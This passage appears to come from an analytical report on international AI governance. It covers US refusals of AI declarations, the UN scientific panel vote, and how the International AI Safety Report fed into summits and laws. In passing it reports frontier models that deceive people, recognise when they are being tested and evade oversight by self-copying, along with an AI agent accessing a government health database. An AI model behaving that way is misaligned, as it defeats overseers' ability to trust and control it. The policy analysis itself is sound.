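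A narrower complaint is that a particular body is overreaching by taking up an issue outside its mandate. Russia told the same Security Council meeting that it struggled to see how AI in general fell under the Council's mandate to maintain peace, and noted that the Council has only 15 members. Yet Russia voted for the UN Panel's members five months later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). A state with this objection may accept the work if another body does it.

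Some governments worry less about a report than about what others will later do with it. Kratsios warned in September 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Such drift could happen without a vote if a finding gradually became the standard by which other states judge a country's conduct. The states that refused to welcome the IPCC's report at Katowice probably feared this too.

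A state that leads in AI may also expect shared rules to restrict it more than they restrict its rivals. An American diplomat told the General Assembly in February 2026 that AI is one of the technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Changing a report's wording or authors would not remove this objection, because it concerns which state is ahead.

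Other objections are easier to meet. Ukraine supported the UN Panel but objected to one of its authors, so replacing that person would presumably have satisfied it. Britain found the declaration at the Paris summit too vague and might have signed a more precise one.

Finally, a government may decline because it is withdrawing from international bodies in general, which has little to do with AI. The United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, a critical newsletter article, notes that Donald Trump rejects global governance altogether and calls it a form of "coercion and dominance". A well-run scientific panel will not change the mind of someone who holds that view.

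### Paris, February 2025

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet at the end of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Sixty-one countries signed it, including France, China, India, Japan, Australia and Canada. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, the signatories affirmed that AI should be accessible, safe and trustworthy. They also wanted to avoid concentrated markets, make AI environmentally sustainable and steer its effects on jobs in a positive direction.

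The American government gave no exact reason at the time, but Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit made its general attitude clear. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also criticised European rules and cooperation with China, and said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He added that AI must stay free of ideological bias. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, was not surprised that this administration would not sign a text about inclusive and sustainable AI, since it objected to those words.

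Vance said the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it, so he did not reject international rules as such. CSIS likewise notes that American officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance when they declined the Paris text; they did so seven months later.

Britain's refusal was harder to interpret. According to Computer Weekly, Keir Starmer's spokesperson said that Britain would join only those initiatives that served its national interests, but did not identify the interest at stake. A government spokesperson was more specific, saying that Britain agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

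Tennison wondered whether Britain objected to anything in the statement or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". No one can rule this out, and a government can have both motives. But people with no reason to please Washington made a similar complaint about the text. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the statement failed to build on the earlier summits' safety commitments and contained no tools for holding companies to account.

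The two governments gave nearly opposite reasons for declining to endorse the same text. The United States said governments were trying to do too much about AI, while the United Kingdom said the text did too little about the hard issues. Counting refusals as a measure of opposition to AI safety would miss this difference.

Neither refusal affected the International AI Safety Report. Britain continued to host it, and the United States kept its seat on the Expert Advisory Panel for the time being.

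### The Security Council, September 2025

The United States let the General Assembly create the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025, although it could have demanded a vote. It demanded one the same day on a routine resolution about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. According to the United Nations, that resolution passed by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions, and the United States cast the only vote against. The American delegate called it a "pro forma exercise" that duplicated other work and distracted the UN from keeping the peace, and she could have made much the same objections to the AI resolution.

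Four weeks later, South Korea convened a Security Council debate on AI. Bengio, one of two experts who briefed the meeting, mostly presented the International AI Safety Report. He singled out its discussion of the concentration of power, malicious use, and the loss of human control over AI. He also spoke as an advocate, telling the Council that he had joined about 200 people that week in calling for international red lines on AI, and asking for better technology to verify agreements between countries that do not trust each other.

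Kratsios thanked Bengio by name, then rejected most of what such a briefing might lead to. He said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to take centralized control of AI or govern it globally, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He argued that broad overregulation encourages centralization, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He described social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" as ideological fixations that endanger progress.

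He acknowledged that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence, destabilize relations between states and strengthen systems of political control. American strength is a plausible answer to these dangers, which come from other people's use of AI, mainly by hostile governments. It is a less obvious answer to an AI system that escapes its developers' control, the last risk on Bengio's list.

Kratsios also proposed an alternative, in which the United States would export complete packages of American AI technology so that allies could build their own "sovereign AI ecosystems" on it. If enough countries use American systems, American standards will spread without a treaty. CSIS connects the export proposal to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which officials wrote that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values,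 and that Chinese influence over these efforts is growing.

According to CSIS, only the United States pushed back that week, and it did not attend the launch of the Global Dialogue the following day. Microsoft and Meta took part.

### The vote of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly voted on whether to appoint the 40 people the Secretary-General had recommended for the UN Panel. The United States asked for a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's choice. 117 states voted in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, and it is hard to infer either support or opposition from that.

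The American delegate registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted", and did so "with sovereignty in mind". The rest of her statement suggests that redesigning the panel would not remove the objection, because she described both the panel and the Global Dialogue as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" new technology, although the panel has no power to regulate.

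Broadband Breakfast, which carried the Associated Press report, identifies the speaker as Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, and reports two more of her objections. She said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that might be influenced by authoritarian regimes, which want to impose "controlled surveillance societies". She also objected that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "non-transparent way".

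The Secretary-General, António Guterres, replied that he had selected the 40 from more than 2,600 candidates, after an independent review by three UN bodies. The number of candidates does not explain why these 40 were chosen. The Group of 77 and China had also always wanted a transparent, inclusive and merit-based selection, as Uruguay reminded the Assembly on their behalf, and they welcomed the list. Since both sides invoked the same standard and neither pointed to a specific failure, concern about the selection process probably did not decide the American vote.

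Ukraine's objection was much narrower. Its delegate supported the creation of the panel but expressed "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics. He alleged that Neznamov had close links with several Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and said this raised a potential conflict of interest. Ukraine abstained because the Assembly was voting on a single list of 40 names, and it could not reject Neznamov without also opposing the other 39. Mexico's delegate said he regretted that anyone had requested a vote on the list as a whole.

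The UN's account of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention, so it does not show whether Paraguay shared the American objections or whether Tunisia shared the Ukrainian one.

America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did China. The United States had therefore called a vote it was certain to lose badly. If it had only wanted to avoid endorsing the panel, it could have let the appointments pass and read out a statement of its reservations. The recorded vote meant that no one could later describe its position as consent, but it also showed how few states agreed with it.

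### American policy since the vote

Eight days later Kratsios led the American delegation at the AI summit in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said there, adding that the administration had "now said many times" that this was its position, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States still joined the summit's declaration.

At the Pax Silica summit in Washington in June, US officials proposed an alternative to international oversight. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called it "innovation sovereignty", meaning that countries should be free to contribute to the next breakthroughs with trusted partners and should not try to build every part of the supply chain at home. Deputy Secretary Christopher Landau wanted to dispel the "myth of AI global governance" developing at the UN or at the World AI Cooperation Organization,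 which China has proposed. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports both speeches. The United States also led a joint statement on AI opportunity at the summit.

The administration sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, to the Global Dialogue in Geneva that July, although it had called the Dialogue an overreach in February. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. More than 60 ministers attended, none of them American, and Tanner and colleagues describe the US as participating "at the working level".

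At the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not stifle the growth of something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports him saying that the United States would watch AI closely through its Department of Justice. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he also compared the warnings of AI safety advocates to warnings about climate change, which he dismisses.

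The next day, France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Hugging Face breach had happened two months earlier, and Australia's prime minister disclosed that same day that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. At the meeting, Kratsios warned against a drift toward global governance. His position was substantively the same as in 2025, though his tone was a little softer, and he now set a limit on international dialogue rather than rejecting the whole exercise.

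Later that week, the United States agreed to talk to China about some of the same risks. After a three-day summit in Washington, the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Neither government seems to have published an outcome of that dialogue by early December 2026, and no American statement since September seems to have changed the US position on global governance.

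### Why the United States declined the 2026 report

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026 without the backing of the United States, nine days before the vote on the UN Panel. It was unclear at the time whether the US government objected to the content or was simply retreating from international agreements. The government does not seem to have explained itself since, so its conduct is the main evidence of its reasons.

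| What the United States did | If it objected to the findings | If it objected to global governance of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Let the August 2025 resolution pass | No bearing, as there were no findings yet | Awkward, unless policy hardened afterwards |
| Commented on drafts of the report | Fits, if the writers turned its comments down | Fits, if it wanted influence without association |
| Voted against the UN Panel's members | No bearing, for the same reason | Fits |
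| Joined the Delhi declaration and led the AI opportunity statement | Fits, as declarations contain few findings | Fits, if it objects to oversight and not to cooperation |
| Sent an adviser to the Global Dialogue | No bearing | Slightly awkward |

Kratsios's speech of September 2025 is the best evidence that the report's content mattered. He dismissed "so-called existential risk" within about an hour of hearing Bengio summarise the report, including the risk of losing control of AI. Trump's comparison with climate warnings a year later suggests that the president agrees with him.

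But the 2026 edition should have suited this administration better than the first edition did. Kratsios had named three fixations, including social equity and climate, and Bengio's team dropped bias and environmental impacts from the 2026 edition. If content had been the main problem, it would be odd for the United States to keep a nominee on the panel after an edition that covered those topics and leave when they were gone. This is not conclusive, because the narrower scope also gave loss of control a larger share of the text.

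The administration also acts at home as though some of the risks were real. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 executive order that sets up a classified process for designating certain frontier models, and a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access up to 30 days before release. A month earlier, a testing centre in the Department of Commerce, the same department that supplied the nominee to Bengio's panel, had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment. All this came after the refusal, and opinion in Washington may have shifted in the meantime, but officials would hardly have arranged it if they thought the risks were imaginary.

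General policy explains the timing better. The United States had a nominee in July 2025, before Kratsios rejected global governance at the Security Council. By February 2026 he had done so, the country had left two major international agreements, and its diplomats were about to oppose the UN Panel. The consensus in August fits this account if the policy hardened between August and September. Or officials may have disliked the resolution all along and not thought it worth opposing until there were names to vote on.

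The United States has not retreated completely from international bodies, however. At the same meeting where the United States voted against the UN Panel's members, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the unit that inspects the UN system, and nobody asked for a vote. The United States also kept signing statements about AI. It chooses texts that promote adoption and avoids bodies that might judge how well states manage the risks.

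Most of the reasons Lovelace gave the Assembly apply poorly to Bengio's report. No UN body controls it, so it cannot exceed the UN's mandate. Britain, a close US ally, hosts it. China has a nominee on the advisory panel, but it had one in 2025 as well, and the Americans have since shown that they will discuss AI incidents with Beijing directly. Only the worry about drift applies without much adjustment. Bengio may have made that worry worse by calling for red lines in the speech presenting the report. A suspicious official could have concluded that the chair wanted the findings to lead to the kind of agreement the administration opposed, though no one has reported that anyone in Washington reasoned this way.

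Another, more mundane explanation would account for why the United States commented on the draft but declined to endorse the report. A lawyer in the Department of Commerce can send comments on a draft without attracting much notice, but the White House would care whether the country's name appeared in the front of an international report on AI risk, especially after what its own science adviser had said. The comments could then have been entirely cooperative, and the refusal could have come from people who had never read the report. No document confirms this, but it requires fewer assumptions than a dispute over particular findings, which neither side has ever mentioned. On the present evidence, general policy is the more likely cause, perhaps with some distaste for the subject of loss of control.

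### The case for declining, and the replies

Defenders of the American position seldom discuss the International AI Safety Report and argue about the UN instead. *Kratsios On AI*, from the Lexington Institute, a think tank in Virginia, praises Kratsios for telling the Security Council that the UN will not dictate American policy on AI. The argument, pieced together from the speeches, is roughly as follows.

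American companies built most of the frontier of AI without direction from the state. As Landau put it, "governments didn't build the frontier of technology here." An international body would give a say over that work to many governments that would lose little if it slowed down. Some of those governments are authoritarian and would like to use the language of safety to justify censorship and surveillance. Central control is also dangerous because whoever captures the centre controls everything. It is therefore safer to spread the technology among friendly states and let each make its own laws. An official who accepts this argument will see little reason to endorse an assessment, since endorsement strengthens the institutions that might one day make the rules, and Americans can read the assessment anyway.

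The last step is stronger than critics tend to admit. The UN Panel makes no recommendations, and its members have been careful to keep to that mandate. Yet on the day their *Preliminary Report* came out, Guterres told governments not to wait, and less than three months later he called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, as Xinhua reported. Politicians are supposed to build on scientists' work in this way, so a government that does not want such a framework has some reason to resist at the beginning.

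The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, responded to the American criticism in 2025 by saying that the UN was not regulating AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. This is accurate, but it does not answer the objection, which is about what comes later.

CSIS has a better reply, because it accepts the administration's own aims. If the danger is Chinese influence over international bodies, American absence increases it. CSIS describes a leadership vacuum that China appears ready to fill, both on AI and at the UN more widely. Absence matters more in the Global Dialogue, where governments speak and negotiate, so a country that sends no one, or only junior officials, gives up influence. It matters little on the UN Panel, because neither the American nor the Chinese government can change the text, and two Americans serve on the panel whatever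 their government thinks.

Axios (2025) raised a different risk, that the United States might be left out of any global agreement on how to respond after an AI disaster. Exactly that outcome seems unlikely, because other states could hardly contain a failure at an American company without American help, and so would want the United States included on almost any terms. The United States can also make its own arrangements when it wants them, as its incident channel with China shows. The risk is greater for other countries, since a channel between two governments doesn't help a country like Australia when an American AI agent is found in its health data.

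The companies have also undermined part of the case for refusing oversight. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight in the same week that Trump called it a globalist scheme. Leading firms can have selfish reasons to want rules, because rules may burden smaller competitors more, but it is awkward to refuse oversight on behalf of the people who built the technology when two of the most prominent are requesting it. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, concluded that the White House and its allies were "lonely" in insisting that American development must accelerate without government ground rules, and that even Xi Jinping took a different position.

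The objections to a powerful global regulator are much harder to apply to a report that recommends no policy, whose writers can ignore every government's comments, and which the United States had already helped to review. Those objections would deserve an answer even if only one state raised them, because a government is not wrong just because it is alone.

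## How a report enters later agreements

American officials fear that findings about AI will drift into international rules. For that to happen, someone has to carry a finding out of a report and into a text that governments adopt. There are five main routes:

- Agenda: organisers give the report a place on a meeting's programme, or delegates take up a subject because the experts raised it.
- Shared categories: negotiators define a term or sort the risks as the experts did.
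- Citation: governments name the report in a text they agree on.
- Thresholds: governments agree to act once a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk, and take that level from the report.
- Domestic law: a legislature or regulator writes the report's findings or categories into rules for companies.

Of the ways a report can enter a later agreement, citation is the easiest to check, but it is poor evidence of influence. A diplomat can cite a report that nobody in the delegation has read, and an official can copy a report's definition without citing it.

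### Seoul, May 2024

Governments adopted three texts at Seoul, all reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the main declaration. It does not mention the International AI Safety Report, but in it the leaders "look forward to" the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

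The same leaders said more in an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They said they intended to "leverage and promote common scientific understandings" in order "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". They gave the International AI Safety Report as an example of an assessment that could supply these understandings. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU chose to "note the publication" of the interim report. They also resolved to work together on future reports and looked forward to the full edition.

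The sentence in the annex is the strongest that leaders have agreed on at any of these summits because it connects the report to policy, though it still lets each government decide when using the report is appropriate. The ministers used the verb "note", which the United States had been willing to accept at Katowice. The United States joined all three Seoul texts, and China joined none.

The ministers also recognised that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The report could have informed this agreement, which is closer to the threshold route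 than any other summit text.

The interim report by Bengio's team had covered both dangers, but it is an unlikely source because it came out on 17 May, four days before the summit. On 8 May the European Commission had asked for permission to sign the three texts, so much of the wording was presumably settled by then. Governments' nominees had read drafts of the report and may have passed on ideas from them. But there was also an older source, the Bletchley Declaration, which had singled out biotechnology and problems of control before Bengio's team existed.

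### Paris, February 2025

The full edition appeared twelve days before the Paris summit. The UK government said in a press release that the report would inform the discussions there. In the same release, France's minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, praised the team and said its work should continue in the long term.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement. EU delegations received its near-final text, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), nine days after the report came out. That text does not include the thresholds that ministers had planned to propose by the summit. It does not mention the report either, and the signed version does not seem to have added a mention.

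The drafters left out the existing scientific assessment but acknowledged initiatives by the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. They also chose to "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and to "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel on AI, which had not yet been created.

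The participants agreed on a few things that the report might have informed. They recognised the need for a network of observatories on AI and jobs, welcomed another on AI's energy use, and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. The January edition had sections on the labour market and the environment, but governments had many other sources on both, and nothing in the wording suggests that they used this one.

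### New Delhi, February 2026

The Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not mention the report either. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it. The participants mostly "take note of" or "recognize" voluntary initiatives, such as a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses and a playbook on training workers.

In one paragraph that overlaps with the report's subject, the participants observed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices. Anyone building such a collection would benefit from what Bengio and colleagues wrote that month about models that can tell a test from real use, but the participants did not link the Commons to that work.

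Ninety countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, have endorsed the declaration. The United States is among them. The countries are:

Albania, Armenia, Australia, Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Bhutan, Bolivia, Botswana, Brazil, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Canada, Chile, China, Colombia, Costa Rica, Croatia, Cuba, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Egypt, Estonia, Ethiopia, Fiji, Finland, France, Gambia, Germany, Greece, Guatemala, Guyana, Hungary, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Iran, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Kyrgyzstan, Latvia, Liechtenstein, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Maldives, Malta, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nepal, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Oman, Paraguay, Peru, the Philippines, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Russia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia, Seychelles, Singapore, Slovakia, Slovenia,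 South Korea, Spain, Sri Lanka, Suriname, Sweden, Switzerland, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Trinidad and Tobago, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uzbekistan.

Press counts from the time are slightly lower. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives 86 countries and two organisations, so a few governments must have joined later. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the text was expected on Friday but came out late on Saturday, supported by both the United States and China.

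Governments that support the report share responsibility for the omission. Of the 29 countries listed in the 2026 edition, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the declaration. India, the host, had written one of the edition's forewords.

The available drafts don't show whether India left the report out to get the United States to join the declaration, after Washington had just declined to back the report. The version that EU delegations received on 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost word for word the final one, so nobody removed a reference in the last days. An earlier draft might have contained one. But the Paris text had also omitted the report a year earlier, when the United States still had a nominee on the panel. A simpler explanation is that France and India each wrote a declaration about its own priorities, which were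 not the subject of the report.

The publication schedule also makes it harder for the report to influence summit declarations. Bengio's team has published each main edition between four days and about two weeks before a summit, which is good for press coverage but too late to change a text that dozens of ministries have already cleared. The two Key Updates of autumn 2025 came out early enough for the Delhi summit but had no visible effect on its declaration.

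### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN Panel must present its findings at every Global Dialogue, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains. At the Geneva Dialogue on 6 July 2026, the presentation had a separate one-hour slot between the opening ceremony and the governments' segment, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

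Guterres introduced the report before its authors did. According to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he told delegates that they now had "a shared base of evidence" and drew three warnings from it: AI is spreading faster than institutions can adapt, a handful of companies and countries control the most advanced systems, and AI-generated lies can be as persuasive as the truth. Johnson reported in *From AI to 'killer robots'* that Bengio then told the meeting he saw no sign of progress slowing, and repeated the finding that frontier models can deceive people and recognise when they are being tested.

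The General Assembly set the meeting's themes in August 2025, almost six months before the panel had any members, so the report did not determine them.

Guterres also used the occasion to call for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating their risks, which fits the panel's finding that such methods are lacking. He proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would test systems that children can reach, prevent their AI from generating sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to human help. The panel had documented much of the harm the pledge addresses, although Guterres credited the UN, its member states and others in general terms. His initiative on AI's environmental footprint cannot have come from the published report, because he had announced it two weeks earlier.

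The Geneva meeting's formal product was an 18-page summary that the co-chairs published on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Governments did not negotiate a text there, so they had none in which to cite the report. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) makes the meeting sound more decisive than it was.

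The co-chairs' four areas of emerging convergence, as the UN Innovation Network reproduces them, do not mention the panel. In the first, which is closest to the panel's work, the co-chairs wrote that AI will deliver on its promise only if "capacity, not access alone, is built". The panel had drawn the same distinction, but capacity-building had also been governments' first priority in the consultations before the meeting, so the co-chairs could have written that sentence without reading the report. The co-chairs also singled out the protection of children, which both the panel and Guterres had stressed.

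The four areas leave out some parts of the report. According to Fudan University, the panel pointed to a need for continuous monitoring, incident reporting and more independent testing of models, but none of these is in the four areas. Loss of control over AI is also missing.

Even the convergence the co-chairs found may be weak. They counted human rights as one of the four areas. But *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis of governments' statements published by EJIL: Talk!, found that the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights in theirs, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked them explicitly. The theme that recurred and might lead to commitments was access to AI technology and the ability to govern it. The co-chairs acknowledged continuing disagreement about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

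According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the panel's next annual report is to inform the second session, due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as co-chairs on 16 October 2026.

This time governments are supposed to agree on priorities. The mandate, as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, requires the new co-chairs to hold consultations to reach "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". The result will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027 and would be the first text negotiated within the Dialogue that could draw on a UN Panel report. For its report to have much chance of being used, the panel will need to publish it well before the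 meeting, giving delegates more time than the five days they had in Geneva.

### A research agenda in Singapore

Experts have taken up the International AI Safety Report more thoroughly than diplomats have. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), published on 8 May, presents the result.

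The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities states that it "builds on" the International AI Safety Report. It takes its definition of general-purpose AI from the report and adopts the report's "defence-in-depth" approach, which relies on several layers of protection. It groups research topics into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release, and it links its section on risk assessment to the matching chapter of the report. The report was a main source, but the Consensus also draws on at least a dozen other research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

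Some of this influence probably came through people involved in both documents, so some resemblance is to be expected. Bengio sat on the planning committee. Sören Mindermann, scientific lead of the report's first edition, coordinated the writing with Stephen Casper and others. Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, also took part.

The Singapore Consensus is not an agreement between states, and its contributors, including the officials, spoke only for themselves. It leaves out policy research, but it identifies work that rivals might share because the work gives nobody much of a competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Its first example is carefully defined risk thresholds. The Seoul ministers had planned proposals on that subject, but the Paris statement contained none.

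Song and colleagues also describe the report as "backed by 33 governments", when it was backed by 30 countries and three international organisations. This small error shows how a citation can overstate an endorsement.

### Laws and codes

Claims that the report has entered domestic law come largely from the July 2026 meeting of policy specialists that Tanner and colleagues summarised without naming the speakers. Participants thought views of AI risk were converging across international forums, partly because of the two big reports. They also said California's SB 53 draws on the International AI Safety Report and that the report's risk categories appear in Chinese AI law. The texts support the claim about SB 53 better than the claim about Chinese law.

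SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state. There are four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk;
3. loss of control that causes death or injury;
4. a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a higher risk of catastrophe.

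In their opening findings, the legislators credited California's working group on frontier AI, not Bengio's team. But the working group had used the report as a source. The legislators also described catastrophic risks as arising from malicious uses and malfunctions, which are the first two of the report's three headings. So the report probably influenced the law indirectly, through a group of local experts whom the legislators trusted. Four months later, the federal government declined to endorse the report's next edition.

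The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The report covers all four. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the code, and Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the report's first edition, was a vice-chair of the same group.

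That is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because the list has an older source. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, two months before the interim report appeared, and the Act's preamble already named weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control. The code does not seem to attribute its list to the report. Bengio and Privitera may well have shaped how the code treats these risks, but its drafters would have had to include most of them anyway.

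The Chinese case is the weakest. The participants did not say which law they meant. The best-known Chinese text that classifies AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. It is guidance, not law, and it separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in how people apply it. The revised version adds wider effects on society. These three groups roughly parallel the report's malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks, but the committee used its own terms and published the first two groups before the report's first full edition came out. The participants may have had a newer rule in mind. If not, the resemblance looks like the result of two groups of experts dividing up the same subject in a fairly obvious way.

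Thresholds in law have come from other sources. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, and SB 53 applies to models above 10^26. EU negotiators settled on the first number in December 2023, and the second appeared in an American executive order that October, both before Bengio's team had published anything. The Seoul ministers wanted to identify thresholds based on what a model can do, but companies mostly set their own in their safety frameworks.

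### Are the citations ceremonial?

A sceptic could say that governments cite these reports for show, because a citation makes a declaration look serious without obliging anyone to act on the science. The record of the summits fits this view. When leaders promised at Seoul to use the report to guide their policies, the interim version was four days old and the full version did not exist. Nine months later, several of the same governments, including Australia, Canada, France and Japan, signed a statement in Paris that did not mention the report. If it had mattered to their negotiators, some of them would presumably have asked for a mention.

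The objection is right about the declarations, except that a ceremonial sentence can help a project continue even if it has no effect on policy. When the ministers at Seoul resolved to advance future reports, they renewed the mandate of Bengio's team, which probably made it easier for the team to keep getting funding and nominees.

But the sceptic's test is the wrong one for laws, where the influence seems greatest and the citations are missing. Better evidence that a report changed a text would include:

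- a passage that is absent from drafts written before the report came out and present in those written afterwards;
- a definition, a figure or even a mistake that the drafters could only have found in the report;
- a negotiator's account of a government giving way because of a finding;
- a rule that governments revise after a new edition revises the evidence.

The Singapore Consensus meets the second standard because it takes a definition from the report and acknowledges the source. SB 53 partly meets it, through the working group. No declaration meets any of the standards. The February draft of the Delhi declaration cannot meet the first because it dates from a week after the report. Nobody who negotiated these texts seems to have described a finding that changed a government's position.

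The consultations before the New York session could provide a fairer test. If governments draft their common understandings before the panel publishes its 2027 report, anyone who obtains both that draft and the final text can compare the two. A new sentence on, say, independent testing of frontier models would be good evidence of the report's influence, especially if a government that had resisted it earlier accepted it in the final text.

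## Whether shared science makes agreement more likely

Agreements between states on AI are too few and too recent to show whether joint assessments help to bring them about. The idea is older than AI, however, and governments have tried it for decades on the ozone layer and the climate. It rests on a short argument:

1. States fail to cooperate against a danger partly because they disagree about how serious it is.
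2. A joint scientific assessment narrows that disagreement.
3. So a joint assessment makes agreement between them more likely.

Guterres and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, both argued in February 2026 that a shared understanding makes agreement more likely, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). "Without a common baseline, fragmentation wins," Guterres said. Smith said people often disagree about a solution because "they don't have a common understanding of the problem".

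Smith is surely right about some disputes, but two towns can agree exactly how often their river floods and still argue for years about who should pay for a flood wall. A better flood report won't help much in a dispute like that. So the argument depends on how much of the failure to cooperate would remain if every government accepted the same facts.

### Expert communities

The best-known account of how experts can change what states do is Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal International Organization. Haas called such experts an "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim.

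Officials who don't understand a technical problem can't easily tell what their country's interests are, so they ask experts. The experts explain its causes and the likely results of acting, and sometimes tell the officials what the state should want. If the experts also gain influence inside ministries and international secretariats, their views become part of routine policy. A government they have persuaded may then influence others.

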